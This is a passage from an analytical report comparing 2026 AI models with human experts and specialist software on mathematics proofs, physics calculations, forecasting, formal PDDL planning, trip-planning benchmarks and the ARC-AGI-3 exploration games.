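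Adamczewski and Bloom built a benchmark to avoid these problems. Bloom maintains a website of problems posed or studied by the mathematician Paul Erdős. He chose 68 that were still open in August 2026 and looked especially hard and interesting. Each model gets one attempt at each problem, with $300 of computing, 72 hours and no human guidance. It must write its proof in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. GPT-6 Astra solved two problems (3%), and four other models solved none.

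Astra got 97.6% on FrontierMath's Tier 4, seven out of ten on First Proof and 3% on open Erdős problems. The Tier 4 problems have known answers, and the First Proof problems have known proofs of a few pages. Nobody knew whether the Erdős problems had a proof within reach, so a low score on them is weak evidence of whether Astra is better or worse than a mathematician. Few mathematicians could settle two of them in three days each.

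A larger budget or a different approach can change the result. By 29 October, 17 of the 68 problems had solutions from one source or another, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of these came from OpenAI, which published a batch of proofs on 6 October. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 open problems and published results on 372, or roughly 9%. The model solved 63% of those completely and special cases of another 27%. Each result took about three hours of ordinary ChatGPT Pro computing on average. OpenAI withdrew three proofs within days and repaired 14 others, which Leech and colleagues consider normal for research mathematics. Because the number of attempts is public, these results are a better guide to ability than most announcements. But OpenAI published the prompts for only ten of them, so outsiders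 can't check how much direction the model had on the rest.

For other results, the human share is easier to describe:

- In August, an internal version of Astra found solutions to ten open problems, using about $2,000 of computing in total. People then prepared the manuscripts with the same model, according to OpenAI's statement, which the blogger Zvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, quotes. The model found the arguments and people helped to write them up.
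- In September, about 10,000 OpenAI agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about whether the equations of fluid flow can break down. They took 88 hours. Live Science (2026), in *Why would you ruin your career?*, reports a dispute over the credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of his unpublished work with Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic. OpenAI denies having seen that work.
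- In November, Alpöge and Anthropic's Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed and probably the best-known open problem in mathematics. Alpöge guided the approach, and has said that Claude pulled far ahead towards the end, as Zvi reports in *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The Lean community certified the proof the next day.

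The Riemann proof is the most impressive of these as mathematics, since mathematicians had been trying to find one for more than 160 years. First Proof is a more useful measure of what a model can do alone, because nobody knows how far Claude would have got on the Riemann proof if Alpöge had not chosen the approach.

A Lean certificate shows that a proof is correct, whether a person or a model found it. A mathematician still has to check that the formal statement matches the original problem and judge whether the result matters (SiliconANGLE, 2026).

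Expert guidance isn't always necessary. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) reports that some of the people who prompted AI agents to solve open problems had no formal mathematical expertise. Working mathematicians have so far used AI mostly as an assistant. Epoch AI's *AI in math* found that 25% of the mathematics preprints posted in August 2026 acknowledged using AI, up from 4% in April, but only 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

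### Calculations in theoretical physics

*TheoPhysEval* tests physics with 50 unpublished problems written by specialists in fields from fluid flow to quantum gravity. Chandra and colleagues describe them as "turn-the-crank" research problems, in which a known technique extends a known result. Most contributors took a calculation from one of their recent papers and changed it enough that the old answer would not help.

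One problem concerns a black hole in a four-dimensional spacetime. The solver has to find a paper that treats a similar case in five dimensions, rework its equations for four, and write a program to solve them, taking care where the equations become singular. One of the original paper's authors needed about a day to do this. The researchers estimate that other experts would have needed several days before AI agents existed, and that only a few had the right background.

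GPT-6 Astra, using web search and programs it wrote, got 49 of the 50 final answers right. The run cost $116, or about $2.30 per problem. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 got 46, and the other three models got between 21 and 34. Without web access, Astra's score fell only to 46 and Opus 5.5's didn't change. Some of these problems require formulas that a person would have to look up, so the models had evidently memorised a good deal of the physics literature.

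At first, Astra seemed to have made several more mistakes. The researchers rechecked these cases with the experts and found subtle errors in the experts' solutions, and Astra's answers matched the corrected ones. The experts had chosen these problems, worked in the field and had no strict time limit, so this is fairly direct evidence that Astra is more reliable than they are at this kind of calculation. The comparison is incomplete because no expert tried to solve another expert's problems.

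The weaker models made the mistakes one would expect in long calculations. Gemini 3.8 Flash and the open-weight model GLM 5.3 both used the five-dimensional formulas in the four-dimensional black hole problem. GLM also made a sign error early in a set of linked problems, and the error carried through to the later ones. As a result, it scored lower with web access (21) than without it (26).

Each model ran only once. For a score of 49 out of 50, sampling error gives a 95% range of roughly 90% to almost 100%. The one problem that Astra missed, which no other model solved either, gave a curve and asked for an equation that would produce it, the reverse of the other problems. Chandra and colleagues admit that the expected solution interprets the wording a little loosely. Some contributors had used AI to help solve their own problems, so the researchers can't rule out that some answers had leaked.

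Other physics tests have produced lower scores. In *PHYRD*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested five models on deriving published results and on working out what follows when the theoretical conditions change. The models' accuracy was 49% to 68% on the first task and 19% to 74% on the second without outside material. Zhang and colleagues graded the parts of each solution and found conceptual errors and missing arguments, which checking only the final answer can miss. Faulty grading could also explain part of the gap between tests. In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?*, Ansari, Sun and colleagues (2026) had experts regrade leading physics benchmarks and concluded that some evaluations were broken and that models had nearly saturated the benchmarks.

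### Forecasting and the Brier score

Mathematics and physics problems have answers that someone can check immediately, but forecasters have to judge how likely each outcome is before anyone knows the answer. Researchers usually score these judgements with the Brier score, where lower is better. For a yes-or-no question, it is the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, with 1 for yes and 0 for no.

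Suppose a forecaster gives a bill an 80% chance of passing. The score is (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 if it passes and (0.8 − 0)² = 0.64 if it fails. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 0.25 every time. Forecasters get the lowest, and so best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. If the true chance is 80%, a forecast of 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16, while exaggerating to 100% has an expected score of 0.20.

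ForecastBench, from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), uses the Brier score to compare AI systems with superforecasters, people with a record of unusually accurate forecasts. Half of each round's 500 questions come from prediction markets and forecasting sites, and the other half are generated from data series such as economic statistics. The human baseline comes from 39 superforecasters who made their predictions in a single session in July 2024. AI systems have since answered different questions, so FRI adjusts for difficulty. On market questions, it subtracts the market's own Brier score, so a forecaster gets credit only for doing better than the market price.

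### Have AI systems caught up with superforecasters?

In July 2026, FRI announced that AI models had likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench. An AI system called Cassi had also ranked above them on market questions for the first time. FRI said the results were more consistent with parity than with a clear AI lead.

Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' predictions, objected that the human baseline was two years old. It also pointed out that the models could see market prices, and that one model's forecasts followed those prices almost exactly. Dominus (2026), in *The Copier Line*, a pseudonymous analysis of more than 423,000 forecasts, makes it possible to check how much the prices matter. On ForecastBench's index for market questions, 100 is perfect and always saying 50% earns about 50:

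| Forecaster | Index |
|---|---|
| FRI's own test models, without the price | 51.5 |
| FRI's own test models, with the price | 68.1 |
| Anyone who simply submits the price shown | 70.9 |
| Superforecasters | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

FRI's test models did hardly better than always saying 50% when they weren't shown the market price, and even with the price they did worse than if they had copied it. A respectable score on these questions is therefore weak evidence that a model can forecast by itself. But the prices don't explain how Cassi matched the superforecasters, because the superforecasters saw them too, and some wrote that they had relied on them. Because prices were available, the comparison is about small improvements on the market's forecast.

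That improvement is hard to measure. Cassi's average Brier score was 0.022 better than the market's and the superforecasters' was 0.017 better, but the margins of error are several times larger than the difference between them. The superforecasters' figure comes from only 57 resolved questions. Dominus also found that, after correcting for the number of tests, none of the 527 forecasters, human or AI, clearly beat the market price they had seen. With so many entries, one may look better than the superforecasters by luck. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* had reported this objection from superforecasters months before the parity claim.

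The age of the human baseline seems to matter little for the market questions. Dominus reweighted the superforecasters' results to match the mix of questions that AI systems had faced, and the superforecasters' lead over the market hardly changed. A more serious limitation is that the superforecasters forecast only once, and the baseline leaves out what good forecasters gain by working in teams and updating their predictions as news comes in. FRI planned a new round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, which should allow a fairer comparison.

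### Metaculus's contests

The forecasting platform Metaculus runs contests in which people and AI systems, or bots, answer the same questions at about the same time. In its spring 2026 contest, ten professional forecasters with excellent records on the platform competed against the ten best bots on 99 questions. The questions were about events that had not happened yet, so no model could have seen the answers in training, and Metaculus hid the professionals' forecasts from the bots.

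The professionals won by an average of 1.25 points per question, which is well within the margin of error, so their lead could be luck. A year earlier, in the second quarter of 2025, they had led by about 20 points. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio between the probabilities the two teams gave to the actual outcome. A 1.25-point lead is like giving that outcome 80% when the other team gives it 79%, and a 20-point lead is like 80% against 65%.

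Individually, the professionals still looked stronger. Nine of the ten ranked above every bot, and two bots narrowly beat the tenth. The bots were evidently much better as a team than alone, since taking the median of several bots' forecasts cancels some of their mistakes. The conditions somewhat favoured the people, who had three days for each question and could discuss it with each other, while the bots had an hour and a half. Most of the best bots used versions of GPT-5, and nobody has published a similar contest with the models released in the autumn.

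Despite the arguments about them, Metaculus and ForecastBench have similar results. In both, the best AI systems of 2026 are so close to the best human forecasters that the available questions can't show which are better. Metaculus provides stronger evidence because the AI systems and humans answered identical questions. Its result also suggests that top human experts have kept up best in forecasting, since the leading models already look more reliable than specialists on short research calculations in physics.

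### Choosing the problem

People chose the questions in all of these tests. Bloom, for example, selected the 68 problems in *FrontierMath Erdős* from 652 for their interest and difficulty. Abouzaid and colleagues consider finding interesting conjectures and useful definitions at least as important as proving things, but they have no concrete proposal for testing whether AI can do it, so First Proof is limited to proofs.

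Before physicists can do a calculation with a definite answer, they have to build a theory, decide what to ask about it and turn that question into something calculable. If the calculation proves too hard, a good researcher finds an easier problem that is still interesting. Chandra and colleagues say current agents are not good at changing direction in this way and, when asked for new problems, tend to dwell on details that physicists would find dull. They stress that this is their own experience and that they can't quantify it. Agents could also improve quickly at these tasks, as they have at solving problems.

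Forecasting contests also don't test the choice of questions. Metaculus and FRI supply precisely worded questions and a date when each answer will be known, while a government or company that wants forecasts must first work out which questions would help it decide. The Decoder reports that the mathematician Terence Tao expects AI to produce proofs faster than people can review them, and expects that mathematicians will still have to decide which results matter and what research should aim for.

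## Can language models produce plans that work?

Formal planning problems specify every rule of the world in which a plan has to work, so a computer can check each step. This makes them a good test of the common complaint that language models' plans sound sensible but would fail if anyone tried them. In *On the Planning Abilities of Large Language Models*, Valmeekam, Sreedharan and colleagues (2023) distinguished knowing which actions are available from ordering them so that none interferes with another. They argued that to write a wedding plan, a chatbot mostly needs to know what people do at weddings, and that readers are usually forgiving about whether the steps would fit together.

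### A truck and a parcel

Planning researchers usually write their problems in the Planning Domain Definition Language (PDDL). Suppose a truck is in Leeds, a parcel is in York, and the parcel has to get to London. The truck, the parcel and the three cities are the problem's objects. A PDDL domain file defines the facts that can be true of objects, such as a parcel being in a truck, and the actions that change those facts. A separate task file lists the objects, the initial state and the goal.

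Every action has preconditions, which must be true before anyone can take it, and effects, which are the facts it makes true or false. This is the action for loading the parcel:

```
(:action load
  :parameters (?parcel ?truck ?city)
  :precondition (and (at ?truck ?city) (at ?parcel ?city))
  :effect (and (in ?parcel ?truck) (not (at ?parcel ?city))))
```

Loading requires the truck and the parcel to be in the same city, and it puts the parcel in the truck. Unloading does the reverse, and driving takes the truck from one city to another.

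A validator is a program that checks a plan by working through it from the initial state. Before each action, it checks whether the action's preconditions hold. If they don't, it rejects the plan; otherwise, it applies the action's effects. After the last action, it checks whether the goal has been met.

| Action | Precondition | State afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Start | none | truck in Leeds, parcel in York |
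| Drive from Leeds to York | truck in Leeds: true | truck in York, parcel in York |
| Load the parcel | both in York: true | truck in York, parcel in truck |
| Drive from York to London | truck in York: true | truck in London, parcel in truck |
| Unload the parcel | truck in London, parcel in truck: true | truck in London, parcel in London |

A plan that begins by loading the parcel in Leeds fails at the first step, because the parcel isn't there. If a plan leaves out the unloading, every action in it is possible, but it fails at the end because the parcel is still in the truck and the goal is to have it in London.

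Driving to London first, then back to York for the parcel and to London again, also works, but it takes five actions instead of four. Satisficing planning accepts any valid plan, including this one, while optimal planning accepts only the shortest.

Planning software can also come with guarantees. A planner is sound if every plan it returns is valid, and complete if it finds a plan whenever one exists. Language models are neither, as Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) point out in *The 2025 Planning Performance of Frontier Large Language Models*. Adding a validator that rejects invalid plans makes the combined system sound but not complete, because the model may still fail to find a plan that exists.

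### The verdict on early models

Valmeekam (2022) argued in *PlanBench* that everyday planning questions can't show whether a model is planning or retrieving something from its knowledge. PlanBench therefore uses the kinds of problem found in the International Planning Competition, a contest for planning programs. Its best-known problems come from Blocksworld, which involves rearranging stacks of blocks on a table. The planner moves one block at a time and can pick up a block only if nothing is on top of it. The main test set has 600 problems with three to five blocks, and the shortest plan for each takes 2 to 16 steps.

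GPT-4 solved about a third of Blocksworld planning problems in 2023. Valmeekam and colleagues also gave 50 people one randomly chosen problem each, and 39 of them (78%) produced a valid plan. Thirty-five of those plans were optimal, although the task didn't require it. With so few participants, the success rate among similar people could plausibly be anywhere from about 65% to 87%. In a second experiment, 48 people saw GPT-4's suggested plan and 49 worked without help. The suggestions made no statistically significant difference to accuracy, speed or mental effort, and three people accepted a wrong suggestion.

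The most damaging result came when Valmeekam and colleagues replaced "pick up" with "attack", "unstack" with "feast" and "on the table" with "planet", but kept the rules the same. The change makes no difference to planning software. Without a worked example, GPT-4's score fell from 210 of the 600 problems to one, and to zero when the new names were random strings. The researchers concluded that the model's earlier successes probably came from pattern matching, since real reasoning should not depend on the names.

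The human participants saw only the ordinary wording, so the experiment doesn't show how much the disguise would have hurt people. I'd expect it to hurt them quite a bit. But a later test makes it hard to blame the vocabulary alone. When the prompt included a dictionary that translated the disguised words back, GPT-4 still solved only about 10%, according to Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati (2024), in *LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?*

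GPT-4 did much better when it received feedback from a validator on the errors in its plans. The 2023 study tested this on 50 ordinary Blocksworld problems that GPT-4 had failed, sending back error messages up to 15 times per problem. GPT-4 then solved 41 of them, after fewer than four rounds on average. With the same feedback, it solved only five of 50 disguised problems that it had failed.

Then OpenAI released o1-preview, an early reasoning model, in September 2024. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati tested it within a week:

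| Problems | Solved by o1-preview |
|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 3 to 5 blocks | 97.8% |
| The same, with misleading words | 52.8% |
| The same, with random strings | 37.3% |
| Blocksworld, 6 to 20 blocks | 23.6% |

No earlier model had passed 63% on the ordinary problems or 5% on the misleading ones. o1-preview's 97.8% was well above the human participants' 78%, though it attempted 600 problems and each person attempted only one, with no practice beyond a worked example. *Planning in Strawberry Fields* (2024), a follow-up by the same group, found a similar pattern in Logistics, which involves delivering packages by truck and plane.

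o1-preview's results on the larger problems were the main reason not to call Blocksworld solved. These problems needed at least 20 steps, and most of those it solved needed fewer than 28. Fast Downward, a free planning program, solved all 600 smaller problems in about a quarter of a second each, regardless of the names used in them. o1-preview took 40 seconds each on the versions with ordinary names and cost about $42 per hundred problems.

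### Hundreds of blocks

Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp tested models on much larger tasks. They generated 360 new tasks, 45 in each of eight domains from the 2023 International Planning Competition, so that the models were unlikely to have seen them in training. The largest Blocksworld task has 477 blocks. Each model received the PDDL files, a checklist of common mistakes and worked examples from two other domains. It had one attempt per task and no tools, so it couldn't write and run a search program. VAL, a standard validator, checked every plan.

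In the original version, GPT-5 solved 205 tasks and the planner LAMA, which Stanford HAI also uses for comparison, solved 204. In the 2026 revision, which tested a stronger model and a stronger planner, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 245 (68%) and the best classical planner solved 234 (65%). A general-purpose chatbot model working without tools can now match software that specialists have refined for decades, at least on these tasks and under these limits.

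The qualification about the tasks is important. Totals hide large differences between domains, as the results for the 2025 models show:

| Domain (45 tasks each) | What the plan has to do | LAMA | GPT-5 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Collect spanners and tighten nuts at a gate | 15 | 45 | 30 |
| Childsnack | Make and serve sandwiches, allowing for allergies | 18 | 38 | 38 |
| Floortile | Have robots paint a floor in a pattern | 10 | 10 | 6 |
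| Transport | Deliver packages with several vehicles | 33 | 27 | 22 |
| Sokoban | Push boxes onto marked squares | 21 | 15 | 9 |
| Blocksworld | Rearrange stacks of blocks | 28 | 21 | 21 |
| Miconic | Take lift passengers to their floors | 45 | 35 | 23 |
| Rovers | Coordinate planetary rovers collecting samples and images | 34 | 14 | 6 |

GPT-5 solved 50 more tasks than LAMA in Spanner and Childsnack combined, and 49 fewer across the other domains. If the competition had left out either Spanner or Childsnack, LAMA would have won comfortably. The near-tie in the totals therefore depends partly on which eight domains the competition happened to include, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's 11-task lead deserves the same caution.

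Spanner and Childsnack probably suit language models because a simple procedure works for tasks of any size. In Spanner, it helps to pick up every spanner on the way to the gate. A model that has worked out this procedure only has to repeat it for more spanners, while LAMA has to search. LAMA's longest plan in Spanner had only 21 steps, against 1,438 in Miconic, which suggests it solved only the small Spanner tasks. Sokoban has no such procedure, since one wrong push can leave a box stuck against a wall.

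The models also produced several valid plans of more than 500 steps. The models in Apple's puzzle study, released months earlier, failed at Tower of Hanoi puzzles that took 255 moves.

LAMA still needs far less hardware. It used a single processor core and 8 GiB of memory, with a limit of 30 minutes per task. DeepSeek R1, the only model in the original study whose size is public, is estimated to need more than 1,000 GiB of GPU memory. GPT-5's runs cost about $100 in total, which is affordable for a study but expensive for problems a laptop can often solve.

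To get the benefits of both, a language model can write the PDDL and leave the search to a planner, much as researchers did with zebra puzzles and a constraint solver. *Toward Secure and Reliable PDDL Formalization of Large Language Models* (2026) does this with a small Llama model and the Fast Downward planner. The planner's guarantee covers only the PDDL it receives, so if the model misdescribes the problem, the plan can be valid for that PDDL but useless for the actual problem. When larger models planned directly in the same paper, GPT-5.2 solved between 6% and 64% of problems, depending on the domain, and Claude 4.6 solved between 56% and 98%.

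All of these comparisons are with software. The human data on formal planning still come from the small Blocksworld experiments of 2023, which used at most five blocks. o1-preview passed that baseline a year later. The 360 larger tasks have no human baseline. Few people would have the patience to write out a 500-step plan without mistakes, so a baseline on such tasks might measure patience more than planning ability.

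### Do the names still matter?

Corrêa and colleagues also gave the models a version of every task in which random strings replaced all the names of actions, objects and facts:

| Planner | Ordinary names | Random strings |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| Best classical planner | 234 | 234 |

Gemini 3.1 Pro solved only 14 fewer tasks when they were disguised, and its score was still above LAMA's 204. GPT-4's score had dropped from 210 to zero when problems with five blocks or fewer were disguised. The 2023 explanation, that models plan only by relying on familiar words, was reasonable for GPT-4 but doesn't fit the best models of 2026.

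Replacing names with random strings still leaves a domain's structure intact, so a model trained on many papers about Blocksworld could recognise it from the pattern of preconditions in its four actions. It could then recall a known strategy and translate it into the new names. That would take a good deal of reasoning, but it isn't the same as solving an unfamiliar problem from its rules. Gemini 2.5 Pro's results suggest that familiar names don't always help. It solved 28 of the disguised Blocksworld tasks and only 21 of the ordinary ones, though in Miconic it solved nine disguised tasks and 23 ordinary ones. Each model had only one attempt per task, so some of these differences may be due to chance.

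Gemini 2.5 Pro also used many more reasoning tokens on the disguised tasks that it solved, which the scores don't show. Another 2026 experiment found a larger drop. In *When Planning Problems Become Hard for LLMs*, Debnath, Adedigba and Mallipeddi (2026) renamed a growing share of the terms in small Blocksworld problems. The share of valid plans fell from 67.5% with no renaming to 40.0% with every term renamed. The model never refused to answer, but it wrote more malformed and impossible actions. The drop may have been larger because answers were limited to 2,048 tokens, which left little room for the extra reasoning that Gemini seems to have needed.

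### Shortest plans

Corrêa and colleagues accepted any valid plan. *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, by Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026), tests whether Gemini 3 Pro also finds the shortest one. In its Blocksworld tasks, a few target blocks, buried in different towers, must be moved into a single new tower. The length of the shortest plan follows from a formula. Each block above a target takes two actions to clear away, and each target after the first takes two more to put in place. If three targets have three, one and two other blocks on top of them, the shortest plan takes 2 × 6 + 2 × 2 = 16 actions.

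Gemini produced optimal plans for some tasks with more than 100 target blocks, while LAMA struggled from about 25. An optimal planner solved none of the tasks. But it had only 60 seconds per task, whereas Corrêa and colleagues had given LAMA half an hour, so this is weak evidence about what planning software can do.

The tasks also suited the model. With one target per tower, clearing and stacking the targets one after another is optimal. When Bohnet and colleagues put two targets in each tower, this routine worked less well. Gemini still solved about 58% of the tasks, but only 10% optimally, and its valid plans were typically 25% to 35% too long. Even in the easier version, it solved only 21% optimally, which is hard to reconcile with the paper's description of near-perfect precision.

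Bohnet and colleagues disguised Blocksworld more thoroughly than random names do by rewriting it as an abstract graph with no towers, hands or tables, which should make it harder to recognise. Gemini still found optimal plans for large tasks, but it began to fail earlier, at around 90 targets, and failed consistently after 150. Its success on the graph version is better evidence of reasoning from the stated rules than success after a change of names alone, although the underlying solution is still the same.

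### Impossible goals and irreversible actions

A good planner should also recognise when no plan exists. Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati made the goals of 100 small Blocksworld problems impossible. o1-preview correctly labelled 27 of them impossible. For 54 it wrote a full plan that couldn't work, and for the rest it returned an empty plan without explanation. It also labelled 11.5% of solvable problems impossible when they were disguised with random strings.

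*Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (Miro-Lopez-Feliu et al., 2026) found the same weakness. It described 50 planning tasks in ordinary English and checked every action against a hidden PDDL version. Ten of the tasks were impossible. The models recognised this in under 10% of attempts and almost never gave up on a solvable task, so they seem to have assumed that every task could be done.

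The same study compared writing a complete plan with acting one step at a time. The best setup solved 78% of the solvable tasks by writing a plan, but no setup solved more than 40% by acting. In principle, acting can't be harder here, because an agent could work out the whole plan first and then carry it out within the budget of actions. But the agents usually acted without checking the current state, and a single impossible action ended the attempt. Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues justify this strict rule by pointing out that an impossible action in a real system might be unsafe or illegal.

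Elaborate prompting methods used 5 to 22 times as many tokens as simply asking for a plan, without a clear gain. The choice of model mattered more than the prompting method. The models included Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, which is older and cheap, so the 40% figure is a poor guide to how a frontier agent would perform now.

### Planning a trip

Most people who ask an AI for a plan don't write their request in PDDL. *TravelPlanner* (2024) was an early attempt to test more ordinary requests. It has 1,225 travel requests, grouped by trip length and number of firm requirements, and the agent must look up information with search tools. People wrote plans for the 45 training examples, but these serve as demonstrations and don't provide a human score. Later researchers found the test too coarse because its plans only divide a trip into days, so a day's plan can look reasonable even if the train leaves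 before the museum visit ends.

*DeepPlanning* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark from Alibaba's Qwen team, has 120 trip-planning tasks, each in Chinese and English, and 120 shopping tasks. For a trip, the agent has to search thousands of records on trains, flights, hotels, restaurants and sights in Chinese cities, then write an itinerary scheduled to the minute, with prices and a total. For a shopping task, it must fill a cart with the right products and use coupons to reach the lowest total, which sometimes means choosing a more expensive item. The agent has access to the rules and doesn't have to discover them, but many of the facts it needs are not in the request.

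An itinerary counts as correct only if it passes every check. One of the paper's sample trips shows why this strict standard makes sense. Three people travel from Hefei to Nanjing for two days at a total cost of 2,923 yuan. On the second day, they spend 09:00 to 12:30 at the Nanjing Museum, have lunch, walk around a shopping street, and reach the station at 16:23 for a train at 17:48.

Suppose the museum actually opened at 10:30. If the rest of the day took as long as planned, the travellers would reach the station at 17:53, five minutes after the train left. Unless there was a later train, they would need another night in two hotel rooms at 441 yuan each, bringing the total to 3,805 yuan. One wrong opening time would break the timetable, the hotel booking and any budget under 3,800 yuan. Someone checking each item separately might still give the plan a high mark.

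Qwen's *DeepPlanning* leaderboard gives these results as of March 2026, averaged over four runs:

| Model | Common-sense score, trips | Personal requests met, trips | Trips fully correct | Carts fully correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 86.1% | 80.3% | 61.5% | 56.2% |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 83.3% | 35.0% | 61.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 79.3% | 70.9% | 22.7% | 51.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 67.1% | 57.7% | 5.9% | 61.6% |

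Claude Opus 4.6 had the best average over trips and carts, at 58.9%, followed by GPT-5.2 at 48.2%. The best result on trips rose by more than 26 points in about two months, from GPT-5.2's 35.0% in January. The leaderboard doesn't include models released since March.

The common-sense score is the share of eight categories, such as opening hours and correct arithmetic, in which the itinerary has no errors. GPT-5.2 did well on this score and on personal requests, but it got only about a third of its trips entirely right. That is close to the 31% expected if its mistakes were independent and it had an 88.5% chance of passing each category and an 83.3% chance of meeting the personal requests.

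By the same calculation, Claude Opus 4.6 should have got only 24% of itineraries right. It got 61.5%, so its mistakes must have been concentrated in fewer itineraries. The scores imply that its average faulty itinerary passed about 64% of the common-sense categories, compared with 82% for GPT-5.2. A traveller might prefer Claude's faulty itineraries, since several obvious faults are easier to notice than a single wrong departure time.

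Some of the failures on shopping tasks came from errors in the benchmark. The March update revised several of these tasks and corrected wrong answers, and GPT-5.2's share of correct carts rose from 54.2% to 61.4%. The trip scores may also contain errors, because a Qwen model converts each itinerary into a standard format before a program checks it.

Zhang and colleagues examined 140 failed attempts by Claude Opus 4.5. The most common errors were in fitting the parts of a plan together, such as scheduling overlapping activities or choosing a poor combination of coupons. The model also missed limits that the user had not mentioned, such as when it tried to book four people onto a flight with two seats left. It was better at following explicit requests, such as for a three-star hotel. Sometimes it found the right price but wrote down a different one. It did worse on seven-day trips than on two-day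 trips, as expected, since a mistake on any day can ruin the plan.

Human reviewers checked that every DeepPlanning task has a solution, but the published results include no score for people attempting the tasks. The time required would make such a comparison difficult. GPT-5.2 made about 224 look-ups per trip, and a travel agent making the same number at one minute each would need nearly four hours.

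## Can models plan in a world whose rules they have to discover?

In March 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation released ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of 135 small video games. Unlike a PDDL file or a DeepPlanning request, the games come with no written rules. People could usually make progress within minutes, while the best AI models scored under 1%. By November, one model had scored 100%, although its score depends heavily on what the harness lets it remember.

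### A game without instructions

The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells. Depending on the game, the player can press up to five keys, undo moves and click on cells. Nothing explains what the keys do or how to win. The designers left out letters, numbers, familiar symbols and conventions such as green meaning "go". The grid changes only when the player acts, so quick reflexes don't help.

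A new player has to press something and see what happens. One of the public games, tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. The player has to find out how to get around, what happens when they meet a guard, and how the patrols move. Each game has at least six levels. The first is an easy introduction, and later ones combine rules from earlier levels, so a player who passes the first by luck will probably get stuck later.

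The benchmark's paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, 2026), lists four abilities that the games require: exploring, working out the rules, identifying the goal, and planning a route to it. The formal planning tests covered only the last. To limit the role of luck, the designers aimed for levels that random play would solve less than once in 10,000 tries.

Anyone can play 25 of the games. ARC Prize keeps 55 semi-private games for testing companies' models and another 55 for its annual competition. The hidden games are harder than the public ones and mostly use different rules, so practising on the public set should help less.

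### ARC-AGI-2, the static predecessor

ARC-AGI-2, from March 2025, does not involve exploration. Each task shows a few pairs of coloured grids in which the same rule turns the first grid into the second, and the test-taker has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize tried the tasks on more than 400 untrained people, who took about five minutes per task on average. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) concludes that people can solve every task without training, a claim about the panel as a whole rather than each member.

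The winning entry in ARC Prize's 2025 competition scored 24%. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 Astra at 95.8% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.8%. Some of this progress may come from training on similar puzzles. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3, the model's reasoning used the same number-to-colour mapping as ARC tasks ("Green (3)"), although the prompt had not mentioned ARC or given any colours. ARC Prize took this as a strong sign that the training data contained a lot of ARC material.

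Some models scored high on the static puzzles of ARC-AGI-2 but low on the games of ARC-AGI-3. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 92.5% on the puzzles in July but 7.8% on the games. Inkling 2 Small, a model from Thinking Machines, scored 81.7% on the puzzles and 2.55% on the games in November.

### How the scoring works

Completing a level earns credit according to action efficiency, which is how few actions the player needed relative to a human baseline:

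level score = (human actions / AI actions)²

If the human baseline is 10 actions and the AI also takes 10, it scores 100%. With 20 actions it scores 25%, and with 100 it scores 1%. Squaring the ratio makes trial and error expensive. ARC Prize caps each level at 115%, so that one lucky shortcut can't dominate the result. (The formula printed in the paper would allow 132%, but the paper's text also gives 115%.)

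Later levels count for more. Level 1 has a weight of 1, level 2 a weight of 2, and so on. This invented example has five levels, as in ARC Prize's own examples, and the AI fails to finish the last one:

| Level | Weight | Human actions | AI actions | Level score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 10 | 10 | 100% |
| 2 | 2 | 20 | 40 | 25% |
| 3 | 3 | 20 | 20 | 100% |
| 4 | 4 | 30 | 25 | 115% (capped) |
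| 5 | 5 | 40 | not completed | 0% |

The weighted average is (1 × 1 + 2 × 0.25 + 3 × 1 + 4 × 1.15) / 15, or about 61%. The AI could not have scored more than 10/15, or 66.7%, without finishing the fifth level, however well it had played the first four. The benchmark score is the average over all games.

Only moves in the game count as actions. A model can reason at length or run a program between moves without losing points, so the score measures how much experience of the game it needs, not how much computing it does.

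To save money, ARC Prize also stops a model that has used five times the human number of actions on a level. It considers the effect on scores negligible, since such a level would earn at most 4%. But the model then can't attempt the later levels, which carry more weight, so the rule could hurt a model that is slow to understand a game but efficient afterwards.

### Who the human players were

ARC Prize tested about 500 members of the public in San Francisco. It did not select them for skill at puzzles, so the human baseline describes ordinary people, not experts. Participants earned roughly $130 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they solved. They had never seen the games, got one attempt at each, and received the same information as the models. Usually ten or more people tried a game, and ARC Prize kept it only if at least two of them finished every level.

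This is the basis for ARC Prize's statement that humans can solve 100% of the games. The typical participant did much worse. ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* lists 342 attempts at the 25 public games, and only 145 (42%) completed the whole game. All ten players who tried r11l finished it, but only two of 14 finished bp35. For an average participant, these completion rates rule out the blogger Alberto's claim in *OpenAI GPT-5.6* that people reliably score over 90%.

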